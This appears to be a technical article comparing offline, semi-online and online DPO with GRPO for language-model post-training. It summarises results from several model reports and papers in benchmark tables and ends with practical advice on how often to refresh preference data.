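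Each refresh also adds a fixed delay, since training waits for the longest response and for the generation engine to load new weights. If the delay is 3 minutes, three refreshes add 9 minutes and 100 add 5 hours. Asynchronous systems hide much of this delay by generating and training at the same time.

### Semi-online DPO against GRPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta varied the interval between refreshes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied the policy's weights to the generating GPUs after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline when the weights are never copied, and what they call semi-online in between. They compared these runs with GRPO, which they kept strictly on-policy.

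For mathematics, a program checked each final answer. The code formed a pair from one correct and one incorrect response and skipped prompts where all responses were correct or all were wrong. The table lists accuracy in percent on three sets of test problems, averaged over 50 solutions to each problem:

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
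| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

DPO with a refresh every 100 updates achieved all of online DPO's gain over offline DPO on MATH-500 and 91 percent of it on NuminaMath. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within the margin of error. On AMC23, the standard errors are 4 to 7 points, so even the offline result is hard to distinguish from the others.

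For open-ended requests, an 8B reward model scored the responses and the code paired the best with the worst. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, with length control, and on Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
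| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four columns, semi-online DPO recovered 87 percent of online DPO's lead with s = 10 and 90 percent with s = 5. GRPO scored slightly lower than online DPO on average but highest in the last column, so neither loss is clearly better.

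These runs still refreshed the data many times. The open-ended runs lasted 1,500 updates, so s = 10 means up to 150 refreshes. In mathematics, one pass over the training problems at s = 100 would include about 40 refreshes. On open-ended requests, training became too unstable at s = 100. The results show that the policy doesn't need new samples at every update, but they don't show that two or three refreshes are enough. In the DP3O experiments, three rounds of iterative DPO gained about 9 points over offline DPO, but there was no fully online run to compare with.

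Two design details may have widened the gap between offline and online training. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model at each refresh, while the offline run kept it fixed. The open-ended runs used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so each prompt came up about 48 times. An offline run with many more prompts might have done better.

Refreshing the rankings also caused problems. In mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes collapsed into very short answers. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues divided the reward by length when choosing checkpoints. They also reduced sudden divergence by raising ε, a small constant that the Adam optimiser adds to each gradient's recent size before dividing the gradient by it, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for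 mathematics. When ε is tiny, Adam takes full-sized steps even if the gradients are weak and noisy.

### What developers chose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta refreshed its preference data over six rounds of post-training, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Meta trained mainly on the newest data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so the pairs stayed close to what the policy would write. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computation for large models and scored better, especially on instruction following.

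Tülu 3 combined offline preference training with reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes the recipe as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a rule-based verifier in place of a reward model. The last stage uses mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program can test.

The Olmo 3 reasoning models follow the same order. Their DPO stage used 200,000 pairs, again with Qwen3 32B's responses chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. *Olmo 3* reports that further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses made the policy worse, although the same responses helped when paired with worse ones. Its developers could not easily use a judge and a varied pool of generators here, because few open models reveal their reasoning. The 7B model's scores after each stage show how the two methods divided the work:

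| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement in programming and most of the improvement in chat. The model got slightly worse at following precise instructions with DPO but improved by 13 points with reinforcement learning, which could reward it for meeting each constraint.

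Developers of several 2026 models moved preference training online. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral trained its 3B, 8B and 14B models with online DPO, using two new responses per prompt and soft labels from a ranking model. The team found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version.

Online DPO could correct the policy's own faults. Some responses repeated themselves endlessly, and the code automatically marked these as losers. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also used online DPO, to avoid a mismatch between the data and the policy, and reports that endless outputs fell to 3.8 percent.

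*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, ends with GRPO against a public 8B reward model. It uses GRPO rather than DPO so that the reward acts on the policy's own responses. This stage comes last to give the policy less time to learn to exploit the reward model. Mellum 2 uses no learned reward. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data, so a reward model would only have added noise.

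### Offline and online DPO in one recipe

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes open models of 8B and 70B parameters, compares several combinations. For the offline data, 24 models answered each prompt, and a large judge picked the best and the worst answer. The online runs sampled from the current policy and used a smaller judge. In the 8B trials, all runs started from an SFT checkpoint:

| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
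|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs mixed in each batch | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Offline DPO achieved 81 percent of online DPO's gain on the development benchmarks and 56 percent on the held-out ones. Training on both offline and online data worked better than training on either alone, probably because the stronger models' answers contained things the policy could not yet write. The combined runs also had more training, so the benefit may not come entirely from the mix.

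The released 8B model nevertheless used online DPO alone. For the 70B model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the developers ran an offline stage first. The offline stage used 16 computing nodes, and the online stage used 144, including 16 for the judge. But the offline dataset had required 6.2 million responses, while the 70B online run sampled only about 1.9 million. The developers published the pairs, so other teams can use them without generating those responses again.

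In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert considers DPO a way to build a good model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well in recipes like Olmo 3's, where the model learns from many teacher models. He thinks most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He also cites Liquid AI's LFM2, which used DPO on partly refreshed data before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

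### Before or after reinforcement learning

Recent recipes put the preference stage in different places:

| Order after SFT | Examples |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO, then reinforcement learning with mainly checkable rewards | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online preference training | Ministral 3's reasoning models, Apertus 1.5 8B |
| Reinforcement learning, then offline and online DPO | Apertus 1.5 70B |
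| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards only | Mellum 2 |

NVIDIA's recipe also has its preference stage late. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments and then RLHF.

An early DPO stage can teach the policy from stronger models' answers, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue in their survey of post-training that outside responses can introduce behaviour the model wouldn't reliably produce, while its own samples show the mistakes it makes. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning worked better from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint.

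However, a better offline score doesn't guarantee a better final model. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with many different SFT losses, then applied the same reinforcement learning on logic puzzles to each. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss with the best score before reinforcement learning produced the worst model afterwards. They did not test DPO, but DPO checkpoints could have the same problem. A short reinforcement-learning trial from each candidate checkpoint would show whether they do.

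Preference training late in the process mainly improves conversation. Reasoning models often solve hard problems but chat poorly, and Liu and colleagues found that online DPO after GRPO clearly improved the chat scores of the 8B and 14B models. Their 3B model didn't improve much on public benchmarks, though it did in internal human tests.

The policy may lose skills it has just learned. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained first on mathematics and then on open-ended requests, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.7 to 33.3 percent. The reverse order kept it at 54.7 percent, and mixing both kinds of prompts in each batch kept it at 57.3 percent. In chat tests, both of these policies also beat the one trained only on open-ended requests.

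This loss is avoidable. Preference training after reinforcement learning raised Apertus 1.5's mathematics scores by 4 to 5 points, using preference prompts that included mathematics and code. A developer who puts preference training last should therefore include some prompts with checkable answers and test the model's earlier skills at every checkpoint.

### A research agent trained on stored pairs

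Fresh samples cost much more when the model is an agent, because a research agent may search the web dozens of times before answering and the developer pays for every search. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B research agent entirely offline to avoid these costs during training.

The team had an AI system generate 66,000 questions that require several searches. Proprietary models then attempted the questions on the live web. After filtering out wrong answers and failed tool calls, the team had 33,000 trajectories, which record an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these and had it produce several new trajectories per question. An AI judge scored the new trajectories, and the code paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. The team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, which left about 21,000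 for DPO.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B, trained with online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average, but most of the agent's ability came from the SFT stage. OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three benchmarks, but their training data differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training.

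Other agents' results before and after reinforcement learning are more informative, but mixed. On BrowseComp-ZH, WebSailor-v2, a 30B agent, improved from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive, a 9B agent, fell slightly from 15.7 to 15.1. Online training can improve scores far more than OffSeeker's DPO stage did, but not reliably.

In a separate trial, Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 updates. The searches cost about $350, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, which leaves out the searches made while preparing the data. Trajectories averaged 11.2 tool calls in a sample of 5,000 questions. At that rate, the 33,000 SFT trajectories contain about 370,000 calls, which would cost about $370 if all were searches at the team's price of $1 per thousand.

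With offline training, a team therefore still pays for interaction, but only once, and can reuse the trajectories in every later run. This saving matters more for long runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that DeepDive's reinforcement learning required over $4,300 in searches. Stored trajectories also protect training from rate limits and from changes to the web.

### Choosing a schedule

A developer can settle most of the choice between one offline run, a few refreshes and online training with five checks:

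1. Count the available pairs. With tens of thousands of suitable pairs, an offline DPO run is an inexpensive first test. With few or none, sample responses from the SFT model and rank them.
2. Measure the distance between the data and the policy. Compare the average log-probability per token that the SFT model gives the chosen responses with the average for its own samples. If the chosen responses are far less likely, fine-tune on them first or add ranked samples from the SFT model.
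3. Test the judge on about 200 pairs of new responses that people have labelled. Agreement near 50 percent means that a refresh would mostly add noise, so new human labels are the better investment. Agreement near 73 percent would match that among InstructGPT's labellers.
4. Estimate the cost of one refresh, including generation, judging and outside services. If it takes less time than the training that follows, several refreshes are affordable. If it takes much longer, reuse each set of responses for as many runs as possible.
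5. Check the hardware. A single group of GPUs can alternate between generation and training in a few long rounds. A separate group for generation makes it practical to refresh every 5 to 10 updates or to train asynchronously.

After each refresh, an independent judge should compare the new policy with the previous one. If the new policy is no better, more refreshes with the same ranker are unlikely to help.

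Suppose a small team wants to tune an 8B chat model on eight 80 GB GPUs and has 60,000 public pairs. Full DPO training fits in memory, so the team can begin with short trials of different β values and learning rates. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how texts about AI affect a model's behaviour, reports DPO runs of 5 hours on six B200 GPUs after cutting examples to 2,000 tokens, which made training nine times as fast and kept 87 percent of the responses complete. The team's older GPUs would take longer.

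A refresh with 10,000 prompts and eight 300-token responses per prompt requires 24 million tokens, which takes 25 minutes on eight GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. The team should therefore follow the offline run with two or three refreshes, provided that a public reward model passes the judge test. It has little reason to build an online system unless the third refresh still brings a clear improvement.

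The choice is different for a laboratory training an agent whose attempts last 20 minutes. Suppose it can run 1,000 attempts at once and wants 16,000 in total. Generating them all with one policy takes 16 waves, or 5 hours and 20 minutes. Three refreshes take 18 waves, or 6 hours, because the last wave of each round is only partly full. With 100 synchronous refreshes, generation takes over 33 hours because the laboratory runs only 160 attempts at a time.

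This laboratory should start with SFT on successful attempts by a stronger agent, then run DPO on its own agent's best and worst attempts, refreshing the rankings two or three times. If a program can check the results and the agent sometimes succeeds, asynchronous reinforcement learning is the next step. WebSailor-v2's improvement shows how much this step can add, and DeepDive's result is a reason to run a short trial first. The trial should start from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints, since the higher-scoring one may gain less from reinforcement learning.
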